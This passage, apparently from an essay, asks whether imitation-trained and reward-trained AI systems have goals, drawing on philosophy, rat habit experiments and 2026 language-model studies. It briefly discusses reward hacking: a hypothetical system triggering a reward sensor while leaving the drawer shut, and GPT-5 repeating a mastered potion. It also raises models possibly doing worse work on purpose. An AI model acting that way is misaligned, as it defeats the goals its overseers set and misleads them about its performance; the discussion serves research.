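Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the program corrects each one by the full error. The first time it opens the drawer with the key, the error is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so the estimate for using the key rises to 1. The estimate for fetching the key is still 0, because fetching it earned no reward. The next time the program fetches the key, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, because the estimate for using the key is now 1. The program has learned to fetch the key because of what the key makes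 possible. Tugging at the locked drawer leaves the program where it was, so the estimate for tugging settles at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This is lower than the 0.9 for fetching the key, so the program chooses to fetch the key.

Supervised learning, by contrast, corrects each output against a given answer. If AlexNet calls a panda a bear, training corrects the answer, and the next picture does not depend on the mistake. A clone learns the same way, with the demonstrator's next action as the given answer. If the key had never fitted the lock, the reward-trained program's estimate for fetching it would have stayed at 0, but a clone of people who kept fetching it anyway would have learned to fetch it too.

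Butlin concludes that an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about what follows the system's outputs, and it must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

Under this definition, a robot programmed to take an efficient route through a maze is not an agent, because it learned nothing. A system that learns from reward which of five slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choice does not change the situation it faces next. But a system whose developers freeze its weights after reinforcement learning remains an agent, because that training still explains its outputs. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that reinforcement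 learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

On this account, a clone and a reward-trained program can also differ in what counts as failure. If both fumble with the key exactly as the clone's demonstrators did and the drawer stays shut, the reward-trained program has fallen short of its goal, but the clone has performed its function of reproducing the demonstrators' actions.

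Butlin aims to justify machine learning researchers' practice of calling reinforcement learning systems "agents". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects that this usage assumes an answer to the question of which training procedures produce agents, and recommends the neutral word "policy". This is a good reason not to count the usage as evidence that these systems are agents, but the argument about instrumental value doesn't depend on that usage.

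### Imitators that learn from what they do

Butlin's paper considers the imitation of sequential behaviour, where one system is trained by supervised learning to mimic a record of what a reinforcement learning system did in each situation. Butlin argues that the mimic is not an agent, contrary to some people who take such cases to show that agency does not require reinforcement learning. If the original system fetched a key, for example, the value of fetching it helps explain the mimic's behaviour, because it explains why the original fetched the key and hence what the training data contained. But the mimic's own learning was not sensitive to that value. This argument is very close to the idea of borrowed persistence.

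Butlin applies similar reasoning to language models that have only been trained to predict the next word. Their predictions do not affect the next word in the training text, so Butlin says they cannot learn to exploit the effects of their outputs. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong. Their network learned only from recordings, yet it used the results of its own tests to find a route to a variable that no demonstrator had used. Information about what followed each action influenced both its training and its choices, as the first part of Butlin's definition requires. The network probably fails the second part, because its training promoted accurate prediction and did not score how high the chosen variable went.

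The on-policy method DAgger is another mixed case. The learner trains on situations its own actions produced, but the expert corrects those actions without scoring the whole episode, so Butlin's definition seems to exclude this learner too.

Butlin returned to the subject in "The agency in language agents", about systems that combine a language model with software such as a memory and a loop that queries the model repeatedly. The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, says it is "not obvious that they are agents at all", because they select outputs by querying language models. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise Butlin's answer. A system counts as sensitive to instrumental value if information about goals leads it to change in ways that improve its chances of reaching them over several steps of interaction. One lucky change is not enough.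 The slides report these verdicts:

- A chatbot built on a language model without further training is a borderline case, depending on how systematically it learns from the text in front of it.
- A chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback is an agent, although its training scores replies to single prompts and not whole conversations.
- The simulated townspeople created by Park and colleagues in 2023, which store memories, reflect on them and consult a list of goals, are agents.
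- Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts, is the clearest case.

By this later criterion, a system trained only to imitate can apparently become an agent if it has learned how to learn. For example, Laskin and colleagues trained a sequence model only to predict another program's actions, but the model then improved from one episode to the next when it acted itself.

An agent may still lack desires. Butlin borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, whose inner state makes him turn on radios although he sees no value in doing so. The state is too isolated from his other concerns to seem like a desire. According to the slides, Butlin requires that desires play a part in practical reasoning, and that agents acquire them through processes that tend to make them fit together, such as frustration and reflection. The simulated townspeople fail the second requirement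 because their designers fixed their goals. A customer's goal, by contrast, fits with concerns the locksmith already has, such as earning a living. An imitator that takes a goal from a prompt may have no such concerns.

### Why should history matter?

In a 1991 criticism of Dretske, Daniel Dennett questioned why learning has to connect an internal state to behaviour, when evolution or a designer could make the same connection. Butlin considers the reply that plants and thermostats would count as agents without the learning requirement, but finds it unsatisfying. A better reply may be that agents need some independence from what their designers knew. Butlin admits that this is not a full defence, and grants Dretske the requirement to discuss other parts of the theory.

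Dennett's challenge becomes harder to answer when two systems are physically identical. Philosophers often discuss *swampman*, a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges from a swamp by chance. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent, because it would have no history of learning. Now suppose a cloning run happened to produce the same weights as a reward-trained network. On Butlin's 2022 account, the reward-trained network would have a goal when run, and the cloned one would not. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to look for goals in what a system is like now.

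*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes one such account, which defines an agent by its ability to make counterfactual models of its actions' outcomes, that is, to represent what would happen if it acted in one way or another. A clone would qualify if it had learned to do this, but not if it had only learned to pull when a drawer is closed.

Butlin objects that accounts based on reasoning in the moment have trouble separating AlexNet, an image classifier, from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But DQN learned to press buttons because this led to higher scores later, while AlexNet learned to match labels. The objection will persuade only those who already think DQN is an agent. Someone who defends an account based on reasoning in the moment could accept that DQN has no goals, only highly trained reflexes.

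A system can represent a goal without having that goal itself. Andreas argued that language models can represent a writer's aims in order to predict the text. While the model only reads, it represents someone else's goal, just as a detective can understand a burglar's plan without sharing it. But when the model carries out its predictions, the same representation influences what it does. If having a goal requires only this influence, the goal is the model's own, regardless of where the representation came from.

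### Goals as useful descriptions

Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On a strongly interpretive reading, there is no further fact about whether the system really has those goals, beyond how well these predictions work.

Attributing a goal to the drawer clone can predict its behavior well or poorly. Saying that it wants the drawer open predicts that it will pull when the drawer is closed and stop when it opens. Saying that it wants what is inside predicts its behavior less well, because it also pulls when the contents are already on the table. If it tugs for an hour at a locked drawer with the key beside it, even the first description predicts its behavior poorly.

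Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. Two observers may therefore disagree about a clone's agency because they accept different goals as meaningful, without either being wrong.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that the behaviour of language agents is predictable by folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. In a later paper, they argue that most leading theories of mind would attribute beliefs and desires to such agents. But they do not think behaving as if one had beliefs and desires is always enough to have them. A marionette might behave as if it had desires, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about its movements explain each one. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that they exclude such cases with a "Reality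 Requirement", under which nothing has a mind if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does.

The requirement would exclude a remote-controlled robot, but it does not clearly exclude a clone. The people in the recordings wanted what was in the drawer and had no beliefs or desires about how a future robot would move. Their goals explain the clone's persistence much less directly than an operator's intentions explain the movements of a remote-controlled robot.

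Accounts based on patterns of behaviour already require some coherence among a system's actions. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that accounts based on internal representations should also require mechanisms for coherence, because a system that keeps undoing its own work will struggle to achieve any goal, however well it calculates each step.

An imitator could easily act in ways that undo its own work. If its training recordings mix people filling a drawer with people emptying it, a clone that sees only the current image may put a spoon in and then take it out again. A sequence model could infer from its own earlier actions which kind of person it was copying and continue consistently. Its behavior would really be coherent, even though the two aims came from different demonstrators and chance determined which one it pursued.

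### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) defines wanting in a way close to William James's test. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This does not imply that the AI feels desire. We would not ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

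Soares argues that systems that succeed at long tasks want things in this sense. The world keeps disrupting plans, and a system that turned to a new target after each setback would rarely reach the one it started with. Soares thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for a system to succeed at long tasks without such wanting. The online *Resources for Chapter 3* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly uses "wants" to mean behaving as though one wants something. When Soares wrote the original post, AI was still poor at many long tasks. It has since improved greatly, so it is more important to know what kind of wanting success implies.

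By this definition, a clone can count as wanting an open drawer even though its training scored only how well it predicted actions. Soares expects a system's target to differ from the one its training promoted, and compares this with human evolution. Wanting good meals and friends helped early humans pass on their genes, but people later invented contraception, which showed that reproduction had never quite been their goal.

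Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagreed in a reply to Soares's post. A language model asked how to achieve X can suggest methods that adapt to obstacles, and it may do the same for Y if asked about Y instead. If so, people can control what the system "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't control this way. Christiano thinks a system that gets high reward in many contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. He does not think success at long tasks is the decisive factor.

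Another commenter described an AI that works on a project for six months while a person rates each hour's actions. The AI might complete the project even if it aims only at the next good rating. A commenter more sympathetic to Soares replied that whether people can control a want is separate from whether it exists. That seems right, but for an imitator, changing the prompt is often more informative than adding an obstacle. With Lampinen and colleagues' network, a new cue would have changed the goal it pursued, while an obstacle would have shown only how well it could find ways to reach that goal.

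### Making one's own standards

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents. They draw on embodied and enactive theories, which connect the mind with a living body's activity in its surroundings. They require an agent to be a product of its own activity (individuality), to generate its own norms or goals, and to originate and sustain its interaction with its environment. In their view, language models fail the first condition because their own activity does not even directly affect them. They also fail the second and partly fail the third.

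"Transforming Agency" describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in tasks structured by purposes without having any purpose of its own. This description also fits a system trained to copy people opening a locked drawer. It fetches the key, unlocks the drawer and pulls in that order because those people were trying to get the drawer open.

Reinforcement learning would answer part of the first objection, because a reward-trained system's own actions do change it during training. But its developers choose the reward, so the objection about norms remains. This account also makes it hard to decide what counts as generating a norm of one's own, since people owe many of their goals to biology and upbringing. Abel and colleagues challenge the account differently, arguing that the properties Barandiaran and others proposed as essential to agency depend on a frame of reference,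 including where an observer draws the boundary of the individual.

### Identical twins

Suppose a program learns from reward to fetch a key and open a drawer. Its developers record what it does in every situation it could meet, train a clone on the recordings, and then stop training both systems. The two systems give the same probability to every action in every situation, so no obstacle, prompt or new setting can reveal a difference in their behaviour.

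The accounts still give different verdicts, and different kinds of evidence bear on them:

| Account | Cloned twin | Reward-trained twin | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's conditions | Acts | Acts | Whether learning connected the behaviour to a state that tracks the drawer |
| Butlin (2022) | Has no goal | Has a goal | How each twin learned |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Has a goal if a goal predicts it well | Same as the clone | Behaviour in new situations |
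| Soares | Wants an open drawer if it overcomes enough obstacles | Same as the clone | Behaviour when the usual route fails |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | Is an agent if it models the outcomes of possible actions | Same condition, but possibly a different answer | Internal workings |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Is not an autonomous agent | Probably not one either | Whether it maintains itself and generates its own norms |

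Someone could check Butlin's verdict by changing the training. If the developers repeated the reward training with a key that did not fit, the program would not learn to fetch it to open the drawer. The clone, retrained on the old recordings, would still fetch the key even if it no longer opened the drawer. This would show what each program's learning depended on, but Dennett could accept the result and still deny that this difference in training gives only one of them a goal.

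Examining the twins' internals could reveal a difference in how they now choose actions. One might predict where each action leads and compare the results, while the other makes the same choices from stored responses. How each twin learned does not necessarily determine which method it uses. Q-learning can store the value of fetching the key without representing the unlocked drawer that follows, and a clone could learn to predict the unlocked drawer because doing so helps it predict people.

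Real twins would be identical only in the situations that someone had tested. Their histories would matter even to a follower of Dennett, as evidence about what they will do in untested situations. If the reward came from a sensor on the drawer, Christiano's view suggests that the original might learn to value triggering the sensor. If it understood its surroundings well enough, it might then trigger the sensor by hand and leave the drawer shut. A clone that had only seen the original open drawers would have less reason to do this.

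However, a system trained by reward may still act from habit. Psychologists distinguish habit from goal-directed behaviour by outcome devaluation, in which they make a result worthless and see whether the behaviour stops. Butlin's account is not meant to draw this distinction. The frozen program learned to fetch the key because this led to an open drawer, but if an open drawer became worthless, the program would still go to the hook because its stored estimate would still be 0.9.

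## Experiments that tell a copied habit from a pursued goal

Psychologists who study rats have long faced a problem like the one of interpreting an imitator's behaviour. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it. Or earlier rewards may have tied the response so firmly to the situation that the rat presses without any thought of food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls the first goal-directed action and the second habit. Hull derived striving from associations much like those behind habit. Experimenters tell habit from goal-directed action by changing either the value of the result or whether the action produces it.

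### Making the result worthless

In the classic outcome-devaluation experiments, Adams and Dickinson (1981, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*) explain that the rats developed the aversion by eating sugar pellets and then getting an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

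The lever delivered nothing in the final test, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Illness alone does not explain the difference between the groups, since both had developed an aversion, and later tests showed that the aversions were about equally strong.

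Rats can also fail this test. After long practice they may keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse to eat, which is the usual evidence of a habit. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce one. But in an experiment that rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, rats still passed the test after about 1,054 rewards. They formed a habit when every tone brought a reward, but not when only half did. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

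Dickinson instead proposed that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a link between changes in its behaviour and changes in the result. If something similar held for machines, behavioural cloning would be a good way to produce habits, because a clone's own actions have no results during training. But the recordings it trains on can still include what followed the demonstrators' actions, and Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to use such information.

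### Making the action useless

The companion test keeps the result valuable but stops the action from affecting it. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water, and set the chance of water separately for each second with a press and each second without one. Suppose the chance is one in ten with a press and zero without. If the experimenter raises the chance without a press to one in ten, pressing still brings water as often as before, but the rat gains nothing by it. Hammond's rats pressed less when the difference between the two chances shrank or disappeared.

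Devaluation tests whether the animal acts because it wants the result, and the companion test checks whether it acts because it believes the action produces the result. An animal that passes one test may not pass the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given a drug that can disrupt memory still responded to a change in the food's value, but seemed less sensitive to whether pressing produced the food. A learned association between food and the cues around it may have driven their remaining behaviour.

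An animal can also fail the devaluation test because it has not registered the new value. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They made half the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test also cut back on the first action, apparently because they had needed to find out that they now disliked it.

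People can fail for a similar reason. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) had 107 students press keys for two results that both earned money, then announced that one of them would lose money. Thirty-six students changed their key-pressing relatively little. They also rated the devalued result as more pleasant than the other students did, so some of them had probably misunderstood the announcement and were still pursuing that result. A tester who sees no change in behaviour should check that the subject has learned the new value before calling the behaviour a habit.

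### Four changes to one task

Experiments with people also provide a way to adapt the test to language models. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned which snack a vending machine gave when they tilted it left or right, and had to answer six questions in a row correctly to show that they knew. The experimenters then told them that one snack was worth fewer credits and let them tilt the machine without seeing what came out. A language model could receive the same questions and announcement as text.

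Suppose the stuck drawer contains concert tickets. As before, the demonstrators knew whether the drawer was stiff or locked, but the recordings leave this out. After a system has pulled a few times without success, the tester makes one of four changes. The table shows what four kinds of system should do after each change.

| Change | Latching imitator | Imitator with a copied retry rule | Imitator that infers the demonstrators' goal | System pursuing usable tickets |
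|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message says the concert is off | Keeps pulling | Pulls until the drawer opens | Stops, if the demonstrators would have | Stops |
| A motor now opens the drawer at random times, whether or not anyone pulls | Keeps pulling, even once the drawer is open | Pulls until the drawer opens | Waits, if the demonstrators would have | Waits |
| Someone has screwed the drawer shut, which no demonstrator met, and left a screwdriver | Keeps pulling | Keeps pulling | Uses the screwdriver, if it learned that people do this | Uses the screwdriver, if it knows how |
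| A note says the drawer is locked | Fetches the key if self-delusion caused the latching; otherwise keeps pulling | Keeps pulling | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |

The cancelled-concert test needs a control, as the rat experiments did. The tester could send a second copy of the system a message cancelling a different concert, whose tickets are not in the drawer. If both copies stop pulling, the message may just have distracted them. The drawer should also stay shut after the message, so that neither copy can react to new results.

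The latching imitator and the imitator with a retry rule both keep pulling in the cancelled concert and screws experiments, so those experiments can't distinguish them. The motor experiment can, because only the latching imitator keeps tugging at an open drawer. The note experiment distinguishes them only when self-delusion caused the latching.

Devaluation can also mislead a tester who is wrong about which result the system wants. A system that wants the drawer open, whatever is inside, will keep trying after the concert is cancelled, just as the retry rule does. But unlike the retry rule, it will pick up the screwdriver, so a tester who makes both changes can tell the two apart.

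These tests show what controls a system's behaviour now, which may differ from what controlled its learning. The reward-trained program, for example, learned from reward but acts on a stored estimate.

### An imitator of people who would stop

None of the four changes distinguishes an imitator that infers the demonstrators' goal from a system that pursues the tickets. People lose interest in a drawer when its contents become useless, so a model that learns to predict people can learn to stop for the same reason it learned to retry.

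Suppose, for illustration, that when the concert is off, a system pursuing the tickets stops 95 per cent of the time, an imitator with a retry rule 5 per cent, and a good imitator of sensible people 90 per cent. Seeing the system stop then multiplies the odds that it is pursuing the tickets rather than following a retry rule by 19 ($0.95/0.05$), but multiplies the odds that it is pursuing them rather than imitating sensible people well by only about 1.06 ($0.95/0.90$).

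Developers could train one clone on people who drop a task when its result becomes worthless, and another on people who carry on out of habit after long practice. They could then give both clones a new task whose result becomes worthless. If only the first clone stops, the stopping is copied. If both stop, the way their demonstrators responded to worthless results can't fully explain it, although other training data might still have taught them to stop.

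Another way is to look for copied flaws. Ortega and colleagues' correct imitator keeps repeating the expert's lapses even once it is sure which option is best, whereas a system trying to win would stop. At the drawer, people might give up after twenty minutes because their arms ache. A robot that has no such limit but stops at the same point is probably copying them. This test works only when the demonstrators' flaws are known, and very competent demonstrators have few flaws to copy.

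Three 2026 studies of language models are similar to some of the experiments in the table. None distinguishes a copied habit from a pursued goal, mainly because none varied what the models had learned from.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids written as text. The model could see the whole grid and had to move one step at a time to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell as the grids became larger or more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model had not merely learned to favour one direction.

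The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75 per cent went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

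This resembles the companion test, because fetching the key no longer helps. An agent that fetched every key out of habit would have kept doing so, but this one usually stopped. The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is reasonable evidence that the key's usefulness influenced its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining detours come from associations in the training data, where keys often mean progress in a game. If so, the detours are a copied habit that persists within mostly sensible behaviour. Replacing the key with an object that works the same way but has a made-up name would help test this. The researchers also did not make the goal square worthless, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would stop heading for it.

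They also trained small networks, called *probes*, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best kind was right about 70 per cent of the time, reaching 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. It recovered a blurred map, with the agent and the goal on average less than two squares from their true positions.

The map makes it possible to check whether a wrong move was reasonable given how the model seemed to represent the grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. Some of those matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

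Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activity just after the model had reasoned about the grid, compared with 41.5 per cent from activity before the reasoning. From the earlier activity, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

A probe can find information that the model does not use. To check whether the model used the decoded map, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the markers where the map probes had read the activity had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the map guides the model's choices.

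Even if experiments proved that the map affects the system's behavior, they would not show whether the system is pursuing its own goal or its demonstrators' goal, since a good imitator would also act on a representation of where its demonstrators were going. The internal evidence is more useful for ruling out simple retry rules, which work without a map or a plan.

### Potions that nobody assigned

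*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* examined which goals models choose, whereas the grid experiment gave the model its goal. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions and tried to brew it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. The correct recipes never changed, and some harder potions built on easier ones. At the end, players took a surprise test on every potion, including two that had not been available before. The study compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur. Each model played 50 times.

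People correctly brewed the potion they had chosen 40 per cent of the time while learning and scored 64 per cent on the familiar potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during learning but much worse in the test, apparently because they found one recipe that worked and kept using it. Gemini learned almost every recipe. Claude did poorly throughout. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the drop for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but did not make them choose goals as people did. Replacing potions and ingredients with invented words changed little.

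Copying human choices of goals is a poor explanation of what these models did, because a model that copied them should have behaved more like the people in the study. Even Centaur, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people and brewed them less successfully. But these differences need not come from goals of the models' own. Three of the models tended to favour whichever potion came first in the list, which looks more like a bias than an aim.

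GPT-5's repeated brewing has several possible explanations. It may have been pursuing the message that a potion had succeeded. The researchers compare the pattern to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy source of good feedback. The model may also have copied its own earlier choices from the record. A devaluation test, in which the researchers tell the model that further success with a potion it has mastered counts for nothing, could help separate these explanations. A model that was only repeating itself should keep brewing that potion. Switching to something else would rule out mere repetition, but a model that imitates goal-pursuing demonstrators well would probably switch too.

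### Preferences that do not change effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) came closest to testing whether the value of a result affects behaviour. They first asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and worked out how each model ranked them. The rankings were consistent and predicted held-out choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average.

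The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the writer had been promised.

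Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work. Adding a plea for maximum effort produced the better piece in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so in 61.2 per cent.

The models did no better with a preferred outcome than with none at all, so what a model picks from a pair of options seems to be weak evidence of an end that it pursues elsewhere. Comparing preferred outcomes with low-ranked ones is less informative, because in three of the four sets even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives, and a writer who cared about all of them might work equally hard for each. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by making a food actively unpleasant. The models may have other ends that the rankings did not capture, such as following instructions.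 Their strong response to pleas for effort fits that, but it also fits imitation, since people often try harder when asked.

One result did look like devaluation. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work they did when the prompt promised nothing. The models evidently registered what the sponsor would fund, so the null result for preferred outcomes can't simply mean that they ignored that part of the prompt. A system that wanted to prevent the harm might well do worse work on purpose. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the weaker writing could also be a mild form of trained refusal.

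## Correcting imitators by training them on their own actions

Self-delusion can make an imitator look more determined than its demonstrators, because it treats its own pulls on the drawer as evidence that the drawer is only stiff. More recordings do not remove this error, but training the imitator on situations produced by its own actions can. An expert who knows the hidden context can correct the imitator as it acts, or the imitator can learn from the results of its actions.

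### An expert who answers after every move

Ortega and colleagues call the first remedy *counterfactual teaching*. In the five-armed bandit, the developers would pick the best arm at random before each game and tell only the expert. Each turn then has four steps:

1. The learner gives every arm a probability and pulls one at random according to those probabilities.
2. The expert names the arm it would have pulled at this point.
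3. Training raises the probability that the learner gives to the expert's choice in this situation.
4. The arm that the learner pulled pays out or does not, and only this pull and its result go into the record for the next turn.

The loss is the same as in cloning, but the record is different. The learner chose without knowing which arm was best, so its pulls carry no information about that. Consider all the training games in which the learner first pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Arm 3 is the best arm in about 7.7 per cent of them, so the expert names it next with probability

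$$0.077 \times 0.6 + 0.923 \times 0.1 \approx 0.14.$$

In recordings where an *expert* first pulled arm 3 and got nothing, the expert pulls it again in 27 per cent of cases, which is the deluded imitator's figure. A good predictor learns whichever frequency is in its training data. Counterfactual teaching therefore leads to the correct behaviour without anyone programming the rule for interventions into the network. Ortega and colleagues prove this more generally. If the network is flexible enough, its ordinary predictions $P$ end up equal to the true probabilities $Q$ with past actions treated as interventions:

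$$P(a_{t+1} \mid a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) = Q(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}).$$

The method needs an expert who is available throughout training, knows the hidden context, and can give advice in situations that no expert would have reached. Recordings can't replace the expert, because a recording no longer applies once the learner acts differently from the expert in it. In the prize-or-frog game, a person could fill in the missing frog by reasoning that the expert always knew where the prize was, but that is an assumption about the hidden context. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem and thought a solution would have to add assumptions of this kind.

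### How DAgger differs

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", also has an expert correct a learner that acts for itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start by cloning an expert's recordings. They then run the clone, have the expert give the right action for each situation the clone reached, add these answers to the data, and retrain on everything. After several rounds, they keep the best version. They used the method to steer a car in the racing game *Super Tux Kart* and to play *Super Mario Bros.*

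DAgger is designed to stop small errors from compounding. If a clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert meets, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes. A learner with the same error rate in the situations its own actions lead to would make only $T\epsilon = 0.1$ mistakes on average.

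A learner that could already predict the expert perfectly would therefore gain little from DAgger. But as Ortega and colleagues point out, it would still need counterfactual teaching if the expert had information that the learner lacked. DAgger can teach a driver how to steer back from the verge, which good drivers rarely have to do. A bandit player can learn from counterfactual teaching that its own choice of an arm is not evidence that the arm is good.

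One training run can do both if the DAgger learner remembers its past actions and the expert knows the hidden context. The expert's answers then also correct self-delusion, as they did for the on-policy imitators that Swamy and colleagues studied. But DAgger usually keeps the expert's original runs in its data, where the actions reveal what the expert knew. Some self-delusion may therefore remain until the learner's own runs greatly outnumber the expert's.

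### A padlock with five unknown switches

Douglas and colleagues show that developers can correct a model's delusion without an expert by letting the trained model act and then retraining it on what happened. The hidden context is drawn afresh, independently of what the model does. If the stock in their trading example is equally likely to rise or fall, half of the model's trades lose money, and retraining on all its trades teaches it to predict a profit only half the time.

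They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 two-position switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. Ten positions in the code are the same in every game, while the other five vary. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves.

A small network trained on these games could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the other five. It also learned that the lock opens once a player has finished flipping switches, because it always did for the experts. Douglas and colleagues explain the result using a smaller lock with three unknown switches. If the network flips each once, it has tried only four of the eight possible settings, yet it predicts with near certainty that the lock will now open.

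The researchers then let the network play, marked the games in which it did not find the code as failures, and retrained it on the results. They measured delusion by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probability that the lock would open and the true probability. This standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is zero when they agree. The divergence fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Being certain of something that happens one time in four gives a divergence of 1.3863, and being certain of something that happens about 84 per cent of the time gives 0.1773.

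The network's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A network trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. Almost all of the skill therefore came from the experts' recordings, and retraining mainly taught the network that the lock might still be shut. A player who knew this could try all 32 settings of the five unknown switches. No expert had needed to do so, and the success rate suggests that retraining did little to teach the network to do it.

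### Expecting a weaker player to finish the game

Douglas and colleagues also identify *predictor-policy incoherence*, a fault that can occur without any hidden facts about the world. A model with this fault chooses its next move as if a weaker player will make the moves after it. This is why, in their three-round card game, the model that imitates winners usually avoids opening with a diamond, even though three diamonds always win and it would play the other two if it opened with one.

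Retraining can correct this. The model plays many games, the developers keep only the wins, and the model learns to predict those. Among the random players, one diamond opening in four led to a win, compared with one heart opening in two. Winners therefore opened with a diamond half as often as with a heart, which gives the diamond a probability of 1/3. When the model itself plays, every diamond opening wins, but still only half of the heart openings do. Each round of keeping only the wins therefore doubles the odds of a diamond:

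| Player | Probability of opening with a diamond | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the recordings | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model that imitates the winners | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues give the figure of 1/3, and the later values follow from applying their rule again. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ rounds and $R = 1$ means success, the rule is

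$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = P_{\pi_{k-1}}(a \mid s, R = 1).$$

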